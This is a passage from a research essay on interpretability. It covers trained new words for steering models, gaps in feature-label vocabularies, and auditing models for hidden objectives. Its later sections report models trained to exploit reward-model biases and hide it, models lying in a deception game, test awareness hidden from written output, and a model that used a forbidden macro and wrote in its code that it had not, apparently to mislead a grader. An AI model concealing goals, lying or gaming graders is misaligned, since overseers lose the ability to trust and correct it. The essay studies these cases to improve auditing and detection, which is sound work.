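| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

Gemini wrote the final descriptions and could see how Gemma behaved while answering, so the 83% for long descriptions only partly measures what Gemma can report about itself. For example, Gemma's answers about the word for using "like" were full of "like", and the researchers suspect that Gemini picked up on that.

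A description can also pass the test without matching the concept. The training data for wrong answers came from an instruction to give factually wrong or fatally flawed answers. The long description is instead a request for randomly chosen words, strings of characters and misspellings. It closed 127% of the gap, presumably because gibberish also scores highly for wrongness. Plug-in evaluation shows that a description moves one score in the right direction. Comparing the answers on other qualities, such as fluency, would help show whether the description and the word mean the same thing.

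### The case of "lack"

When the researchers asked Gemma for ten synonyms of the word coined for single-sentence answers, it gave a made-up etymology, Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and synonyms that included "no", "absence" and "lack".

The researchers tested "lack" anyway by adding "Give me a lack answer" to questions. This cut Gemma's average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, closing 65% of the gap. Gemini 2.5 Flash had never received the new word, but its median response also fell, from 37 sentences to 4. When asked for a tiramisu recipe and a "lack answer", Gemma reduced the instructions to "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat."

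Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that people see as unrelated but that has a similar effect on models. It may not be entirely machine-only, because a person could guess that a "lack answer" should lack detail. Not every odd word has this effect, since "record", another synonym Gemma suggested, left the average at 42.8 sentences. Testing many random words would be a better control.

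If a language model labeled a unit "lack", a reader would probably think of shortages or absence, and someone searching the labels for "brevity" would not find the unit. The usual scoring test might not reveal the problem, because the label can score well if the model that writes it and the model that predicts activations from it both use "lack" in the same unusual sense. Gemini's response to the word makes this a realistic concern, at least for two models from the same company, so people should make some of the predictions.

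The problem may extend beyond single words. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) describes strings that look like noise to people but many models understand. When these strings replaced the normal text in questions, models kept 82% of their accuracy on one dataset and 62% on another.

The opposite mistake is to choose a label that makes sense to people but has little effect on the model. "Detailed" was one of Gemma's synonyms for the long-answer word, but asking for a "detailed" answer slightly shortened responses, from 778 words to 733.

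### Traces of the starting word

Some odd synonyms simply describe the word whose embedding the researchers copied to initialize the new word. The short-answer word started as "accurate", and its synonyms were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". The word for frequent use of "like" started as "single", and its synonyms included "solitary", "lone" and "isolated", none of which closed more than 2% of the gap. This doesn't explain why "lack" was a synonym for the single-sentence word, because that word also started as "accurate".

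*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) reports the same problem in a model that takes images and text. When researchers asked the model directly about trained tokens, it usually named the token their training had started from, a space. An earlier paper, *Prompt Waywardness* (2021), goes further and proposes that for any piece of text, there are trained embeddings whose nearest words are that text but that make a model do an unrelated task.

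A model can also use a word correctly without being able to describe it. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, use new words to limit access to unwanted behavior that models pick up in fine-tuning. They trained a word for reckless sports advice in each of three models with 27 to 32 billion parameters, starting from the embedding of "thing". The models were at least 93% accurate at recognizing whether an answer fit the word and which of two answers fit better.

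When Africa and Holmes asked for the word's meaning 90 times, Qwen's most common answer was "imbalance", though it sometimes gave "risky" or "careless". Gemma's most common answers were "understand" and "lied". OLMo's were "entity" and "object", which are close to the starting word.

The kind of training also matters. In a pilot study with two smaller models, Africa and Holmes trained words only through requests of the form "Give me a ... answer". In 11 of 12 cases, the models then couldn't reliably use the word to recognize or compare examples of its concept. So a word that steers a model's answers isn't necessarily one the model can use to name a concept. Training on questions that asked the models to name, recognize and compare examples worked much better.

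### Comparing new words with plain instructions

*Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) repeated the method on another small model, Mistral 7B, and found that an ordinary instruction did about as well as a new word or better. For short answers, the new word closed 95.5% of the gap and the instruction closed 94.8%. For answers suited to children, the new word closed 69.2% and the instruction closed 85.7%.

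Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues also tried five subjects, including islands and payments. Gemma did about as well with a new word as with a plain description on four of them, and somewhat worse on the fifth.

These results support the objection that existing words suffice, but the design of the experiments made that outcome almost inevitable. In each case, the researchers produced the training answers by describing the concept to a language model in English, so they started with an adequate description.

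The evidence on combining new words is mixed. They can evidently work together, as the reply to the objection requires, but they don't do so automatically. When Park and colleagues asked for an answer that was both short and suited to children, the share of the child-friendliness gap that was closed fell from 69% to 23%. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues averaged 52% on pairs of words after training with one form of request and 76% after training with more varied requests. Berthon and colleagues found that words for different skills could work together even when they had trained each one separately.

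### Naming a concept and discovering one

To train a word for dog harnesses, someone has to collect answers or pictures with and without harnesses, so they must already have thought of harnesses. Nearly all the words in these studies have this limit. The method can name a concept only after researchers have found examples of it.

Researchers can partly avoid the limit by using a measurement, instead of a concept, to choose examples. In the position paper, Hewitt and colleagues had an earlier Gemma model score several of its own answers to each question. They then trained a word on the contrast between the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, so that the word would stand for the model's own concept of a good answer.

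When asked for "extremely" good answers in this sense, the model scored its responses 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when asked for "extremely not" good ones. Refusals were often among the lowest-scoring answers, and the paper's example of a "not good" answer is a refusal to provide a tiramisu recipe. The new word may therefore mean little more than answering the question. Comparing it with the ordinary word "good" would show how much the new word adds.

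The new word that comes closest to a discovery refers to answers to which a stronger model, Gemini, assigns a higher probability. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues counted an answer as "likely" if its average log probability per byte under Gemini was at least 0.03 higher than a reference answer's. This criterion is easy to state, but it doesn't identify what such answers have in common.

They trained the "likely" word together with words for short answers and for answers with more numbers. When they used only the "likely" word, 66.7% of Gemma's answers met the criterion. When they instead gave Gemma five examples in the prompt, 28.1% did.

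Much of this success could come from brevity. The table shows the share of answers that had each property when the request contained one or two of the new words.

| New words in the request | Likely | Short | More numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| short | 72% | 74% | 33% |
| likely | 67% | 63% | 29% |
| numerical | 10% | 5% | 97% |
| numerical and likely | 24% | 4% | 77% |

The word for short answers produced likely answers slightly more often than the word trained to produce them. The last two rows are better evidence that "likely" has its own meaning, because adding it to "numerical" more than doubled the share of likely answers without making the answers shorter. But it also lowered the share of answers that contained more numbers, which may account for part of the increase.

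The researchers don't report asking Gemma what this word means, so the experiment shows that a model can learn to follow a concept nobody has described, but not that people learned anything about it. A good description, used in place of the word, would have to raise the probability of answers under Gemini more than a request for short answers does.

The same approach could work for an unlabeled unit. A researcher could collect texts that strongly activate the unit, pair them with similar texts that don't, and train a new word to capture the difference. The word would refer to whatever distinguishes the two sets, even if nobody could say what that was. The model might describe the new word badly or just name the existing word that training started from, so people might still have to learn its meaning from examples, as the grandmasters did with AlphaZero's moves.

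## Safety-relevant features that were missed or found

Labeling a dog-harness unit as a dog unit is harmless, but labeling mistakes matter more for safety-relevant features, whose presence would change a judgment about whether a model is safe. For example, if a model internally represents its situation as a test, its good behavior there is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

Safety-relevant features are especially easy to miss when a vocabulary has gaps. Some are rare, and SAE training tends to learn directions for rare concepts last. Others come from one model's particular training, so no general-purpose list of concepts contains them. A feature can also be spread over several familiar concepts, each with an accurate label. Some features get reassuring labels. For example, if a model's evasive answers tend to open with a compliment, a labeler may well call the unit that tracks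 those answers "compliments".

### A model with a hidden objective

Marks and colleagues (2025) built a model with a planted problem to test whether auditors would find it. The problem involves reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The researchers wrote documents about a fictional University of Oxford paper that listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, but others were harmful, such as a dislike of answers that recommend seeing a doctor.

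They trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on these documents, then taught it to act on 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so. To solve the audit, an investigator has to find the root cause, which is that the model knows about these supposed biases and exploits them. Identifying a single behavior, such as adding chocolate, does not solve the audit.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an AI agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools solved this audit 13% of the time under realistic conditions. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were key to solving the audit.

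According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data lacked the documents about the Oxford paper. The failure came from the SAE's feature dictionary, since any labeler could have written the words "reward model" and "bias".

An SAE trained on the relevant documents is also less useful for discovery than it seems. An outside auditor may not have the documents or know which ones to include. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that such an SAE is mainly a complicated way to search for incriminating training data.

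### The audit with generic tools

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the audit with an NLA and an SAE that they had trained only on generic data. Both read a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias. The investigator was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no information about the original study. It could prompt the audited model in every run, but its other tools varied.

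| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding the NLA | Effect of adding the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | Agents could find the root cause | No reliable improvement |
| Pretraining data only | No benefit, because search alone worked well | No reliable improvement |
| All training data | Higher success rate | No reliable improvement |

In a typical run that succeeded without training data, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read the NLA's explanations of the reply. Some described the behavior as an instance of known reward-model biases. The SAE had directions for individual quirks, including chocolate in recipes, but none for the concept that linked them, so an auditor reading its labels would have had no reason to connect the several accurate descriptions.

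Agents that could search only the pretraining data did better than agents that could search all the training data. The agents apparently expected the problem to come from later training, so they mostly searched the later data when they had access to it. With only the pretraining data, they often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately.

The NLA had an advantage over the SAE because it began as a copy of the audited model. It had already learned about the Oxford paper, and its explanations sometimes named the paper. Auditors with access to a model's weights would have the same advantage in practice. But here the training documents had also described the model's objective in English. A goal that a model learned by trial and error, rather than from documents describing it, might be much harder for an NLA to name.

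The grading also changed in a way that probably favored the NLA. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues thought the earlier rubric gave too little credit to evidence from inside the model, so they added a clause to credit it. This seems reasonable, but the new clause, the new investigator and its new software all make the results hard to compare with the earlier 13% and 42%.

Agents with NLAs did not find significantly more quirks than agents without them. The NLAs mainly helped agents connect a quirk they had already seen to its cause. Even this depended on which layer the NLA read. NLAs that read a layer two thirds of the way through the model often mentioned specific biases but never reward models. An auditor with only one of these NLAs would have ended up with a list of quirks, much as with the SAE.

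### A label from before the training

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, planted the same objective in the open model Llama 3.3 70B and got a more encouraging result from a generic SAE. They examined the 20 directions with the highest total activation at the start of the model's replies. One was active wherever the model exploited a bias, such as by adding needless decimal places, recommending films or encouraging people to vote. It was also active on mentions of the Oxford study.

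So an SAE that had never seen the documents still had a direction that linked the quirks. The direction's label would probably have hidden this, because in the original Llama the direction is active mainly on technical and scientific text, including chemistry terms. A researcher who labeled the directions on the original model and reused the labels after the new training might see "chemistry and technical terms" and miss the connection between the quirks.

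Here the label would have been right at first, but the training changed what the direction responded to. Relabeling the directions on the new model's own conversations might reveal the change. Sheshadri and colleagues already knew the hidden objective when they looked, and they are unsure whether the direction would have helped auditors who didn't know it.

### Reassuring names

James Hoffend, an independent researcher, used the same Llama model to study concealment in *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*. Each of his 3,573 prompts had one answer that hid the objective and one that admitted it. He reported that 43 of the SAE's 65,536 directions were more active on the concealing answers by a strict statistical test.

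One of these directions was active on praise such as "That's an excellent question", and another on stock phrases such as "As an AI language model". An auditor searching the labels for "deception" or "hiding" would find neither direction.

The evidence is suggestive at best. One of the five directions that the post lists as significant doesn't meet the post's own threshold. The difference in the praise direction was still half as large when the original Llama, which has no hidden objective, read the same answers, so part of the effect comes from the evasive answers containing more praise. "Praise" may be the right label for this direction, but a label for the unit alone wouldn't include when the model uses praise to avoid a question, which is what matters for safety.

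In *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism*, Hoffend then followed four of the directions through training. The praise direction showed almost no difference between concealing and confessing answers until the model learned to resist interrogation. Another direction showed its largest difference early, after the model was trained on the documents, and a much smaller one by the end. If these patterns hold up, a monitor built on one version of a model could miss concealment in the next.

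### Deception labels that stayed inactive

A unit with a relevant label can also be inactive when that label matters. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a game in which lying helps a player win. The model gets a transcript of five rounds of play and the secret role of Fascist Leader. Other players then ask it directly whether it is a Liberal or a Fascist. All 38 models in the study lied at least once.

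For Gemma 2, the researchers checked SAE directions whose automatic labels related to deception. Those labeled "deception and betrayal", "falsehoods in political speech" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive during most of the lies. Only one direction, labeled as secrecy in interactions, was reliably active.

Researchers adjusted more than 100 directions in Llama 3.3 70B, most of them chosen for labels about deception or related concepts. The model usually kept lying whether they turned a direction all the way down or up. Turning down a direction for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas.

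There were a few exceptions. Suppressing three directions at once sometimes prevented the lie but made the text much less coherent. Turning up a direction labeled "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced admissions of guilt, which would have been hard to predict from the label.

A likely explanation is that these labels describe a topic rather than an act. The excerpts that led to a "deception" label may have been mostly about deception, but a successful lie isn't. "I am a Liberal" is the same sentence whether it is true or false, so we wouldn't expect a direction that tracks the topic of deception to be active when it is false.

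*The Secret Agenda* has serious limits as evidence. Most models played only a few games, and they were prompted to play ruthlessly to win. A model following this instruction may represent its speech as gameplay rather than deception. The results are evidence against these particular labels, but they don't show that the models have no internal sign of lying.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes the easiest case for a detector as a model with a "deception" feature that must be active whenever the model lies. The directions that stayed inactive while the model lied could not be that feature, though another direction or a combination of several still could be.

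DeLeeuw and colleagues also report that SAE activations did better without their labels. They gave a Llama model 149 prompts about insider trading, and the activations separated replies in which the model made the trade from refusals. But the directions that differed most had labels such as "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns". Replies that carry out a trade naturally contain more trading language than refusals do, so this separation is poor evidence that the activations reveal deception.

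### A topic label can be enough

A label can help an auditor find a problem without naming it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) planted 14 kinds of hidden behavior in 56 models and had an AI agent investigate each model with 13 sets of tools. One behavior was subtle opposition to AI regulation. In one group of models, the agent never found this behavior through conversation alone.

With an SAE, the agent got a list of the directions most active across 50 generic prompts, including ones labeled "AI governance and oversight" and "regulatory frameworks". The labels didn't show the model's opinion of these subjects, but they were enough for the agent to ask about regulation and confirm the behavior.

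This was not typical, and SAEs gave limited help overall. The best tools had another model write many varied prompts instead of looking inside the models, and they raised the agent's success rate from about 37% to more than 50%. Some tools produced good evidence, but the agent failed to use it. SAE lists contain many labels, and an agent that doesn't know what it is looking for has trouble telling which ones matter.

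### Measuring whether a model thinks it is being tested

One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether a model will resort to blackmail after learning that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 declined and wrote nothing about suspecting a test, but an NLA's explanations of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

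Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often this happens. For each transcript, they explained the activations at 50 random tokens of the model's replies, and a language model checked each explanation for references to being tested. They counted a transcript as aware if at least one explanation contained such a reference. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the language model on 97%.

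Nobody can observe what a model really believes, so they changed conditions that should make the belief more or less likely.

| Change | Expected effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compare tests with real use | More awareness in tests | Above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, against 4% for real coding sessions |
| Add or subtract a direction for being tested | Awareness rises or falls | As expected on all six evaluations |
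| Rewrite test prompts to be more realistic | Less awareness | Equal or lower on all eleven evaluations, with some differences within noise |

On 7 of the 10 evaluations above 5%, the model never mentioned being tested in its written output, so reading that output alone would have given no warning. The 4% for coding sessions came from 2 of 50 transcripts, both conversations about designing evaluations.

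The researchers derived the added direction from a prompt that told the model it was being tested. The result therefore shows that the NLA can read such a direction, but not that the model comes to believe it is being tested without being told. The comparison with real use doesn't have this problem, but a model could recognize the format of a well-known benchmark without concluding that it is being tested.

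The NLA also missed test awareness that the model put in writing. On the blackmail test, the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the NLA detected that suspicion. The small sample may explain some of the misses, since the NLA explained only fifty tokens of a reply several thousand tokens long, but even the explanations of tokens right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it.

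The percentages depend on how many explanations the researchers read, so they do not estimate how strongly or how often the model believes it is being tested. If each explanation had a 0.1% chance of being flagged by mistake, about 5% of transcripts would be flagged with 50 explanations per transcript, and about 39% with 500. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the percentages only to compare evaluations or conditions.

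NLAs produce free-form text, but this measurement still began with a concept that people already had, because someone had to decide to look for awareness of testing and tell the grading model what counts. A belief that nobody had thought of could have appeared in the same explanations without being counted.

Researchers have found related features by reading the explanations without a fixed question. Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a task, but it used one and added a line to its code stating that it hadn't. According to the explanations, this was a way to mislead whoever graded the task. Bazzani and Mossing mention a similar case in which Claude Opus 4.8 appeared to reason about a grader, although neither the prompt nor its output mentioned grading.

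An alarming word in an explanation does not prove bad intent. In another test, a tool gave Claude Opus 4.6 the wrong answer to a sum, 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive. A separate analysis supported a simpler account, in which the model had already worked out the sum and relied mostly on its own result.

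### How much does silence show?

Suppose an auditor searches a model's labels for a dangerous feature and finds nothing. The lower the coverage, the less this shows.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 models, 50 have a particular feature. A search detects the feature 80% of the time if its vocabulary covers it, and never raises a false alarm. If the vocabulary is certain to cover the feature, the search finds 40 of the 50, and 10 of the 960 unflagged models (1.0%) have it. If there is only a 50% chance of coverage, the search finds 20 on average, and 30 of the 980 unflagged models (3.1%) have it. A negative result therefore lowers the probability that a model has the feature from 5% to 1% in the first case, but only to 3% in the second.

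In general, let p be the probability before the search, d the chance of detecting a covered feature, and c the chance that the feature is covered. Then

P(present | silence) = p(1 − dc) / [p(1 − dc) + (1 − p)]

Repeating the search helps only with covered features. The last column below assumes that enough independent repeats would eventually detect every covered feature.

| Chance that the feature is covered | After one silent search | After many silent searches with the same vocabulary |
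|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% | close to 0% |
| 50% | 3.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 4.6% | 4.5% |
| 0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

At 50% coverage, repeating the search cannot lower the probability below 2.6%. Adding a second method with different gaps would lower it further. If the two methods' misses were independent, one search with each that found nothing would lower the probability to 1.9%.

The value of c must be the probability that the list covers this particular feature, which may be far below the average. In the earlier example of a model with a million concepts, a list of 10,000 covered 68% of occurrences but only 1% of concepts. Setting c to 68% would give a 2.3% probability that the feature is present after a search that finds nothing. If the feature is no more likely to be on the list than a randomly chosen concept, c is 1% and the probability is almost 5%, so the auditor has learned almost nothing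 from the search.

The detection rate can also be much lower than 80%. *The Secret Agenda* suggests that units with the right word in their label may rarely be active when a model lies. If a search detected a covered feature only 10% of the time, finding nothing would leave the probability that the feature exists at 4.5%, even with full coverage.

Real searches also raise false alarms. Any large model has probably learned about deception from its training text, so finding a unit labeled "deception" is no evidence that the model deceives anyone. Gaps in coverage make alarms less informative as well. Suppose a search also raises an alarm for 10% of the models without the dangerous feature. An alarm would then raise the probability that a model has the feature from 5% to 30% with full coverage, but only to 17% with 50% coverage.

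Bazzani and Mossing suggest three reasons why information may be missing from an NLA's explanations. It may not be in the activations, the training may not reward describing it, or the NLA may not have learned to describe it yet. Only the first is a reason to think the feature is absent, and even then it could be in a layer or at a token that nobody examined.

Activations may not contain the answers to some safety questions. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether explanations reveal if a misleading hint caused a model's wrong answer. That depends on what the model would have answered without the hint. Neither longer training nor better NLAs helped much. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that activations contain little information about what a model would have done, in which case a richer vocabulary wouldn't help either.

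Researchers can estimate an auditor's detection rate by planting problems and counting how many the auditor finds, much as Lancaster tested MEDLARS with articles already known to be relevant. One of Anthropic's auditing agents, which holds hundreds of conversations with a model, found 7 of 10 planted behaviors. But researchers can plant only behaviors they have thought of, so these tests are weak evidence of how well an auditor would find others.

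### Probes for known risks

When researchers already know the risk, they can train a probe on examples of the behavior instead of labeling every unit. The probe doesn't depend on whether an SAE has a direction for the concept or on how that direction is labeled.

*Rift* (2026) reports a lie detector that doesn't use feature labels. In one test, the detector perfectly separated lies that models had made up themselves from truthful answers to the same questions. It did just as well when the models were told to make the lies sound natural and avoid suspicion. Ordinary conversations would be a harder test because they don't include a truthful version of each answer for comparison.

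It can also be easier to change a model's use of a known concept than to label the units that represent it. Anthropic's researchers found a direction for evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 by subtracting the activations for an ordinary prompt from those for a matching prompt that said the model was being tested. They could then reduce the model's evaluation awareness by steering against this direction, without labeling any units.

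Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cites similar work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which simple steering worked better than complex methods. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind now focuses less on understanding models completely and more on tasks connected to concrete safety goals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, in which the team argues for this change, uses the same work as its motivating example.

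Once researchers know what an SAE direction tracks, they can also use it as a targeted detector. OpenAI trained models on wrong information about specific subjects and found that some became misaligned much more broadly. Features for a "misaligned persona" effectively distinguished these models from aligned ones, and OpenAI proposes using such features as an early warning.

For a known risk, then, gaps in the label vocabulary may matter very little, but good examples are hard to get. A probe for deception needs answers that someone has correctly marked as honest or deceptive, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* notes that people may mark them by external criteria instead of by what the model believes.

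Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that asking a model directly, for example, whether a transcript came from an evaluation might also track its suspicions. But the question could lead the model to notice clues it had overlooked earlier, and a deceptive model might not answer honestly.

Neither probes nor questions would have been an obvious way to find the hidden objective, because an auditor would first have had to think of reward-model biases. But once a researcher has seen the idea in an NLA's output, they can collect examples of the model exploiting different biases and train a probe on them. Unlike an NLA, the probe would take little enough compute to run on every conversation.
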